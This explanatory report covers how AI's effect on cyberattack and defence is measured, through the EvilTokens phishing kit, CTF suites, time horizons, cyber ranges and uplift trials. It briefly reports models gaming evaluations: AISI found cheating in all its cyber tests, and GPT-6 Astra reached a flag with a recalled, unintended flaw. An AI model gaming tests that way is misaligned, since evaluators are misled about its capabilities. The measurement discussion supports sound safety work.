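# How AI's Effect on Cyberattack and Cyber Defence Is Measured

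## What is measured, and the basic terms

AI models that write text and code can help people break into computer systems or protect them. AI companies, governments, security firms and academics try to measure how much difference this makes. They test models, run trials with people, read records of what attackers asked an AI to do, analyse attack software, count the flaws found in programs, and add up victims' losses. Their answers often seem to disagree, and a common reason is that they measured different things. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review from the US scientific advisory body, reported that the field has no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, and called the possible shift in balance between attackers and defenders difficult to measure.

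### One rented kit, five kinds of record

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get someone to hand over money, a password or access to an account. Criminals can do this without building their own tools. For much of 2026, they could subscribe through the messaging app Telegram to EvilTokens, a service that supplied fake pages, message templates and a chatbot that read through a victim's inbox and identified who controlled payments. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, gives the price as $1,500 to join and $500 a month, but an investigator quoted by Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, put it at $100 to $300 a month.

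Investigators found the service largely "vibe coded", Greig reported, meaning that its makers produced most of the code by instructing a language model. The security firm mnemonic reached a similar view in *EvilTokens*, which reports that the makers used AI to build the kit and that the kit itself also ran AI. Microsoft and its partners seized the service's websites in September 2026. By then about 1,000 criminals had used it, and investigators had linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes, according to Kapko's (2026) *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*.

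Suppose one of those customers tricks a building firm into paying a false invoice. What would each kind of evidence pick up?

In a model test, a researcher would give an AI model a task like the ones the kit's maker gave it, such as writing part of a web service, and score the result. The score shows what the model can do under those conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

A user trial would recruit people of similar skill, give AI to half of them, and compare what the two halves achieve. If the trial imitates the work of people who make attack kits, it would measure how much programming time AI saves. It would not measure this if it imitates the work of their customers, because a ready-made kit spares customers the programming whether AI or a person wrote it.

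The AI company's logs would hold the requests that reached its own models. These might include the maker's coding sessions and the kit's later requests to analyse an inbox. The customer used only the kit, so he may never appear in the logs as a user. EvilTokens also used several AI models, so one company's logs could hold only part of the activity.

The building firm's incident report would describe a deceptive email, an unfamiliar sign-in and an invoice with the wrong bank details. It would probably contain nothing about who wrote the kit or what tools they used, since help with building a tool usually goes unrecorded.

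Microsoft matched 13 complaints to the FBI, with about $1.7 million in losses, to EvilTokens activity, but told Kapko that it could not estimate total losses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in payments to the operators from more than 700 addresses. This is the sellers' income, not a direct measure of what victims lost, but it suggests that $1.7 million is far too low a total, because a thousand criminals would hardly keep paying that much to steal so little. Multiplying the average loss per complaint, about $130,000, by the 12,000 compromised inboxes gives about $1.6 billion. That figure is also unreliable, because people complain to the FBI when they have lost money, and many of the inboxes may have led to no theft.

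### The stages of an attack

Security specialists often divide an attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use this scheme to organise their tests at Google DeepMind. The last column below applies the stages to a kit like EvilTokens.

| Stage | What the attacker does | With a rented phishing kit |
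|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Picks companies and finds staff addresses |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | Chooses among ready-made pages and messages |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the target | Sends the emails |
| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw or a person's mistake to get in | Tricks the recipient into approving a sign-in |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Keeps access even after a password change |
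| Command and control | Directs the compromised machine or account from a distance | Works through the kit's dashboard |
| Actions on objectives | Takes what he came for | Finds out who approves payments and sends a false invoice |

Real attacks are less orderly. Reading a stolen inbox to learn who pays whom is reconnaissance, and it happens after the break-in.

The stages matter for measurement because AI may help a great deal with one and hardly at all with the next. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, money or skill, and ask how far AI reduces those demands, because help with a stage that already demanded little changes little.

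### Flaws, tools and records

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to breach security. An **exploit** is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A **patch** is the software maker's correction, which protects only those who install it. A **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVE counts are a popular measure because they are public and go back years, but they miss some attacks. EvilTokens, for example, misused a genuine sign-in procedure, so it could empty a company's accounts without adding to the CVE count.

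**Malware** is software written to damage, spy on or take control of another person's system. A **phishing kit** is a package of the pages, messages and supporting services that a phishing campaign needs. According to Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026), criminals used to buy these parts from separate sellers and assemble them themselves. A kit need not install malware on the victim's machine. A **reconnaissance tool** gathers information about a target, such as which of its computers are reachable from the internet, and defenders run the same sort of program on their own networks. An **AI-assisted tool** is attack software that AI helped to write, whether or not it calls a model when it runs. EvilTokens was written with AI's help and also called a model when it ran.

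**Telemetry** is the activity data that security software sends back to its vendor from customers' machines and networks. It can cover millions of computers, but only those of the vendor's customers. The 12,000 inboxes in the EvilTokens case were Microsoft accounts. According to Roberts, the makers of EvilTokens were already working on tools aimed at Gmail, where Microsoft would have had much less data.

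To compare attacks, analysts need common names for what attackers do. Many take them from **ATT&CK**, which the American non-profit MITRE (2026) runs and describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given point, such as getting into a network or keeping access to it, and a technique is a particular way of achieving that aim. Changes to the catalogue can distort comparisons over time. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) show that the April edition split the old "Defense Evasion" tactic in two, and in October MITRE added techniques that involve AI. A rise in recorded AI techniques after that month could be partly due to the new entries.

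### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills, though news reports often call both "hacking". Someone might find a vulnerability by reading through a program and noticing a place where it could write more data into memory than there is room for. To exploit it, an attacker must work out an input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run the attacker's own code. Some people, and some AI models, are much better at one skill than the other.

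*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assesses exploit building and flaw finding separately. It reviews the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. The researchers combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. For finding flaws in source code, they knew of no comparable test that still left the best models much room to improve. They relied instead on CVE counts and statements from companies that had used the model, and their conclusion there was much less firm.

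Defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them, but exploiting them helps too. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers in text, and a person decides whether to trust the answer and does the work. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose its next step, often through a long task without human intervention. The National Academies describe this shift from passive aids to systems that act as one of the things that distinguish the present period. EvilTokens was somewhere between the two, because its software sorted the inbox and suggested a fraud, but the criminal decided whether to go ahead.

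A chatbot's usefulness depends on who is asking, so a test without human users can't fully measure it. Researchers can test an agent alone. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, gives an agent an objective on a simulated network and counts how many steps of the attack it completes. The result depends heavily on the tools and computing budget that the testers allow. An agent's log can show the actions it took, while a chatbot's log shows advice that the user may not have followed.

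### Capability, uplift, observed use and harm

**Capability** is what an AI system can do in a stated test, with stated tools and a stated budget. **Uplift** is the difference between what a person or group achieves with AI and what similar people achieve without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", where AI lets people carry out attacks that were beyond their skill, from "throughput uplift", where AI lets them attack faster or on a larger scale. Microsoft's statement that criminals once needed days or weeks to search a stolen inbox, but needed minutes with EvilTokens, is a claim of throughput uplift that does not come from a controlled trial. **Observed use** is AI use by attackers that someone has seen and recorded. **Harm** is what victims suffer, including stolen money, exposed data and hospitals or factories at a standstill.

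A high reading on one of these four can easily accompany a low reading on the next.

Bluekit, a phishing kit that Varonis described in April 2026, is an example of capability without observed use. Its maker advertised an AI assistant and voice cloning alongside more than 40 website templates. In a test, the assistant produced an organised campaign draft with placeholders still to fill in. SecurityWeek reported that no live campaign had yet used the kit, though strictly this means that none had been seen. Capability and use can also differ widely for the most advanced systems. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) points out that criminals generally lack the money and computing power for them. A record score by the best model may therefore describe a tool that few criminals have.

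The clearest example of use without uplift comes from defence. The maintainers of curl, a very widely audited code library, had Mythos Preview examine their code. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than their earlier tools, which reportedly included AI scanners. The case therefore shows little gain from a newer model over older ones on code that others had already searched thoroughly. It does not show how much AI as a whole had helped curl.

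Uplift can occur without added harm. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on one's own systems, in under three weeks. This work uses an attacker's skills and the claimed gain is very large, but there was no victim. A criminal can also become more productive without doing more harm. If a kit lets him prepare fifty false invoices a day, but each company telephones its supplier before changing any bank details, he steals nothing.

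Arguments about AI and hacking go wrong when someone infers one quantity, such as a model's capability, from another, such as the harm it has caused. Some sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's release brought no catastrophe, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too easy to separate the two models. The absence of a catastrophe was evidence about harm, but it could not settle how capable either model was.

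### The counterfactual

AI's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI, which is called the counterfactual. Researchers can observe only what happened, so they have to estimate the counterfactual, either from a comparison group or by argument.

A trend is easy to misread without an estimate of what would have happened if attackers had not used AI. Axios reported that the security firm Huntress saw device-code phishing, the kind that EvilTokens sold, rise by 1,380% in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. Huntress suspected generative AI because no two messages across hundreds of incidents were identical. But mnemonic notes that the technique was years old and had been maturing for a year, as sellers packaged it into subscriptions and criminals ran it from reputable cloud services. Some of the rise would surely have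 happened without AI, but nobody has shown how much.

Attack volumes can also fall while AI improves. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to Tycoon2FA, another rented phishing service, dropped 92% below its earlier average after Microsoft led an operation against the service in March 2026. The drop did not come from AI models getting worse at writing phishing messages.

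The same reasoning applies to the EvilTokens losses. If the kit had never existed, some of its customers would have rented another, perhaps one written by hand, and others would have given up. AI's share of the $1.7 million is the amount they stole with the kit beyond what they would have stolen without it. Complaints to the FBI don't include that figure.

Counts of vulnerabilities can rise because a new model is better at finding them or because more money is spent on the search. Epoch AI found that the number of serious CVEs from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview reached its first users. There was also up to $100 million in credits to spend on running the new model. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A fair comparison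 would give an older model the same budget. Epoch AI had no such comparison, so it left open how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

Researchers must choose what "without AI" means, and the choice can determine the result. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest timing an AI against people and against tools that do not use AI. The curl maintainers compared a new model with scanners that already included AI, which is a much higher standard. As programmers and criminals come to use AI routinely, a comparison group that works without it becomes harder to recruit and less representative of the people whose behaviour the study is meant to predict.

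## Capability: what AI systems can do in tests

Anyone who tests an AI model's hacking ability has to choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, how long it may work and what counts as success. Each choice can change the score as much as switching to a better model would. The tests now range from puzzles that take a person a few minutes to attacks on current phones and browsers. Researchers have moved towards harder tests because models kept solving the easier ones.

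### Task suites

Many published scores come from suites of short tasks, typically capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Each is a self-contained security puzzle with a string, the "flag", hidden in a small program or server. The model has to find a weakness and exploit it to retrieve the flag. Marking is simple because the submitted string is either right or wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its tasks by how much human experience they usually require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 of them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. The skills tested include finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse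 engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A model's success rate depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Some testers report the average success rate of a single attempt, written "pass@1". Others count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so "pass@8" means at least one success in eight. A model that succeeds on one try in ten scores 10% by the first method, but about 65% by the second with ten tries. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives both kinds of figure for an OpenAI model released in September 2026. On ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and it succeeded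 at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can retry freely, while the first matters more to one who risks setting off an alarm with every failure.

Scores also depend on whether a benchmark gives credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It measures a model's progress on each flaw in 16 steps. An early step is reaching the flawed code, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 32% on this benchmark. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, while the strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On ExploitGym,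 a similar benchmark that gives no partial credit, a model that never managed to run its own code would score zero.

### Time horizons

Percentages from different test suites don't share a scale, so they can't be combined into one trend line. A **time horizon** avoids this problem by expressing a model's ability in terms of task length. The research non-profit METR popularised the method for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

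1. Human experts do the tasks while someone times them. A task that takes an expert an hour counts as harder than one that takes five minutes.
2. The model attempts every task, usually several times.
3. The researchers fit a curve of the model's success rate against the experts' time. Success normally falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
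5. They repeat this for the best model of each period and fit an exponential curve through the results, which gives a doubling time.

A common choice for the curve in step 3 is the logistic. If *t* is the expert's time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). With *b* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. Two studies can therefore report very different horizons for the same model without disagreeing about it.

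AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% success level. For example, AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, though the model may take more or less time. The estimate holds only for tasks like those in AISI's suite and for a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and the limit caps how much the model may read and write.

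In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the 16-minute horizon would double twice in 9.4 months at the faster rate, reaching 64 minutes. At the slower rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(9.4/8), or about 2.26, reaching about 36 minutes.

The estimate nearly halved in three months, which is a reason for some suspicion. AISI fitted its curve to a small number of models, and the earlier estimate used even fewer. To check whether any single model was responsible, AISI left out each one in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is reassuring, and so is METR's figure for software tasks, which AISI puts at 4.2 months over the same period.

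The data on how long the tasks take people is weaker. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks. For the rest, it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. There is very little data at the top end of the scale, where only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and few people have worked through any of the six.

This problem became clear with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models were clearly above the earlier trend, but AISI could not say by how much because the tasks were too easy to show the limits of their abilities.

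Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months among leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months among those released since 2024, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. The best models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 50% success on tasks that take experts 3.1 and 3.2 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the token budget was two million, which is close to AISI's limit.

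The two groups' recent doubling times are fairly close, at 5.7 and 4.7 months, but their horizons are much harder to compare, as an earlier study shows. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would take a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than any of the fitted trends, so most of that jump must come from differences in method. For example, Peters gave each model only one attempt at each task, and models do better when they can try things and correct themselves.

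The token budget alone can have a large effect on results. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary of the Lyptus study, reports that the researchers reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with ten million tokens. Its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the trend's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the same gain would take about ten months. Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because the model repeated only the tasks it had failed.

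AISI deliberately keeps its limit low, because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit also means that models from different years are tested under the same conditions. However, the results understate what a patient attacker could get from a recent model. AISI's summary of *More compute, more capability* (2026) adds that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Newer models make better use of a high limit, so a low fixed limit hides more of their ability.

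### Saturation and leaked answers

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen well below 100%, because some tasks are impossible. In the CyberGym benchmark, models must use descriptions of 1,507 flaws to make programs crash. Epoch AI found that about 5% of those descriptions were too vague to work from. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws probably allow an attacker to run code. A model that scores 60% on ExploitGym may therefore have solved nearly all the solvable tasks.

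Saturated tests can still show that a cheaper or older model has caught up, or that a new version has lost a skill. But they provide little information about the most capable systems, and their number has grown quickly in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired both tests that the company had used to decide whether a model had reached its "High" level of cyber capability.

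The same document shows how a top score can mislead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even with the least reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. But OpenAI's version of the scoring is generous because it counts the best of five attempts at each flaw. A more serious problem is that in one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its code. Testers call this **contamination**, which means the model's training data included the answers or something close to them.

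OpenAI responded by building a new set, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, too late for the model to have read about them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the company's published figures, reports a score of 39% on this set. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws could be harder and the scores may count success differently. Even so, 39% is the better guide to how the model would handle a newly disclosed flaw. GPT-6 Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

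Models can also reach the flag by a route the testers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and has a second AI check that each success came from the intended flaw. These precautions make a score more trustworthy, but they also mean that two scores on the same benchmark may have been produced under different rules.

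### Combining benchmarks: the Cyber-ECI

Combining many tests is one way to deal with saturation, because new tests can take over as old ones become too easy. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, a cybersecurity version of its Epoch Capabilities Index, does this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. A good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other tests link them.

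The roughly fifteen benchmarks in the index vary widely. In the easiest, models turn plain instructions into computer commands. Others are collections of CTF tasks, such as AISI's, which has four difficulty levels, and Cybench, which takes 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench contains 405 "smart contracts", programs that hold cryptocurrency, all of which real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The index also includes ExploitBench, ExploitGym and several simulated networks. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence.

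Epoch AI calculated Mythos Preview's seven-month lead by drawing a straight line through the index scores of leading models since early 2025 and finding when the line would reach Mythos Preview's score. By the same method, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

That interval overlaps with Mythos Preview's, which runs from 3 to 13. The gap between the models may still be more certain than the overlap suggests, because an error in the trend line would move both estimates in the same direction. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's simulated networks. It had nearly saturated Cybench and CyberGym, so those benchmarks could add little to its lead.

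The index is limited by the quality of its inputs. Epoch AI read some scores off published charts and took others from the companies that make the models. It mixed single-attempt results with ones that count the best of eight or twelve attempts. The security company XBOW supplied scores from an internal benchmark, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details of how it worked. The researchers tested some of their own choices and found, for instance, that the result hardly changed with different assumptions about how much of ExploitGym is solvable. Mythos Preview does seem to have been a real jump in exploit building, but the figure of seven months is much less certain.

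### Cyber ranges

Exploiting one flaw is a small part of breaking into a company. An attacker also has to work out the network's layout, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and try another approach when one fails. A **cyber range** tests whether a model can combine these skills in a simulated network where one step leads to the next.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must copy sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the path as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the limit in the time-horizon tests. At that budget, a run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly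 $85.

Results have changed quickly enough that a score needs a date beside it.

| Model | Date of report | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
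| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two **checkpoints**, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. The newer one completed the range twice as often. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's two successes with Mythos Preview's three and described the models as nearly equal, but only the older checkpoint's scores were available at the time.

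The comparison also rested on a difference of one run. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Ten runs are enough to show that a model can complete the range, but too few to rank two models with similar success rates. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes runs that didn't complete the range.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model had completed it by early May 2026. Later that month, AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed it in three of ten attempts. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computer sections, so its failure was almost no evidence that models struggle with industrial equipment.

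Neither range has anyone defending it. Real companies often have staff who investigate alarms and security software that blocks suspicious programs. In The Last Ones, a model can set off any number of alerts without penalty, and the designers made sure that a path to the goal exists. AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered.

How much this matters depends on how well models can avoid detection. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive skills, has a set of 22 narrow challenges in three areas. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every attempt at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In the third area, evasion, which an undefended range does not test, Astra scored 52% against Sol's 51%. This is a single result from a small set of challenges, but it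 is a reason not to assume that progress on The Last Ones carries over to a network with defenders.

AISI wrote in April 2026 that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and that it would build ranges with monitoring and live incident response. Its list of publications up to late October shows no results from such a range. The largest gap in the published evidence on capability is probably how active defenders affect these scores.

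### Tests on real systems

In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular describes a benchmark it built to test whether a model can break into current phones, databases, browsers and other products. Nobody weakened these products on purpose, whereas the flaws in a simulated network are put there by its designers. Each challenge sets the system, the goal and the model's starting position, but lets the model choose how to reach the goal. For example, a model might start with the access of an ordinary app on a real phone and have to copy a private file. Most challenges require the model to discover an unreported flaw, but some use older software with known flaws to test only whether it can build an exploit.

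Challenges are harder to score when nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find. In an ordinary CTF, the author planted the flaw and so knows how hard the task is. With a current phone, nobody knows how hard the task is, and there may be no way in. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how closely experts have already examined the software and what protections it has, and sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the runs, specialists compare the predictions with what the models achieved. They also give separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal.

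GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The gain is large in each of the first three bands, but the bands don't seem to match very well how hard the challenges are for the models. Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Either the predictions were poor or the models find different things difficult than people do. The overall count is therefore more trustworthy than a statement such as "the model can now do Hard tasks".

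Scores from different dates are not comparable either, because software makers fix flaws and newly published attacks make some challenges easier. Irregular saves a dated "snapshot" of the benchmark and says that models should be tested on the same snapshot at the same time. The comparison of Astra with Sol used one snapshot.

Test results for well-protected targets appear to conflict. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened system, meaning one with all its usual protections in place. Astra did break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's sandbox, which confines a program so that a break-in can't spread to the rest of the computer, was switched off. OpenAI's own specialists reported that Astra had defeated both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra took 29 hours to defeat a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections,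 then another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It defeated the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Both findings could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI gave the model source code, web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subordinate agents. That is a lot of help, although the specialists gave no hints. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. A well-funded attacker might have a set-up closer to OpenAI's, but most criminals would not. OpenAI's tests were also demonstrations on targets it had chosen, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

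OpenAI concluded from its evidence that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's results alone would not clearly have justified that rating.

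Scores from spring 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do by the autumn. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, Mythos Preview had an average success rate of 29%, and its successor, Mythos 5, had 37%. About three months after Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

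### How far open-weight models lag

The strongest models in these tests are closed. Users reach them through the company that made them, which can monitor requests, refuse them and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and its maker can't recall it. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match today's closed ones.

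In July 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months. The two ends of the range come from different tests. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few ranges. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

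Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for a later model, GLM-5.3, which was the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI. The index blends many benchmarks, most of them about exploit building, while AISI compared models on its own short tasks and ranges separately. The estimates overlap, and each depends on only one or two models, so the difference between them may not mean much. Lyptus Research's estimate for the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months.

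The date of a comparison between open-weight and closed models may matter more than the choice of test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI notes that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump on schedule. Kimi K3 gave an early indication in July. UK AISI / CAISI found that it did better than GLM-5.2 and completed The Last Ones once, which only four closed models had done before. But it was more than 11 steps behind the strongest US models on the range, and its exploits never reached the top level of ExploitBench.

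A lag in months also doesn't directly measure how much weaker the open-weight models are, because that depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind, about 36% as long. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability widens even if the lag stays the same.

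Lower prices can make up for some of the gap. AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could make about seventy DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, though repetition would not help if the model can never get past a particular step. Models behind the frontier can also write working exploits. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

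## Uplift: what people achieve with AI that they could not without it

Many people who break into computers could do so without AI, so a model's test score can't show how much the model adds to what they do. Researchers measure this with user trials called human uplift studies. The results matter because some AI companies' safety thresholds refer to "material uplift".

"Uplift" has several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no people. AISI uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, which covers defenders as well as attackers.

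### Three measures that can disagree

Let p₁ be the share of people who complete a task with AI and p₀ the share who complete it without. Let t₁ and t₀ be the average times they take. Researchers then report uplift in one of these forms:

- as a difference in success rates, p₁ − p₀, in percentage points
- as a ratio of success rates, p₁ / p₀
- as time saved, either t₀ − t₁ or the speed ratio t₀ / t₁

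Suppose AI raises the completion rate on an easy task from 60% to 78%, and on a hard one from 1% to 4%. The increase is larger on the easy task in percentage points (18 against 3), but larger on the hard task as a ratio (4 against 1.3). If a thousand people try each task, AI adds 180 successes on the easy one and 30 on the hard one. Which increase is worse depends on what success at each task lets someone do.

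Ratios are unreliable when the baseline success rate is low. If one person in a hundred succeeds without AI, one more success in that group halves the ratio, and if nobody does, the ratio is undefined. AI can also change how fast people finish without changing their success rate, for instance if everyone would have finished anyway. Readers can't convert one measure into another without knowing the baseline. This is a problem in biology, where *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.53-fold uplift from one trial beside comparisons of average scores from others.

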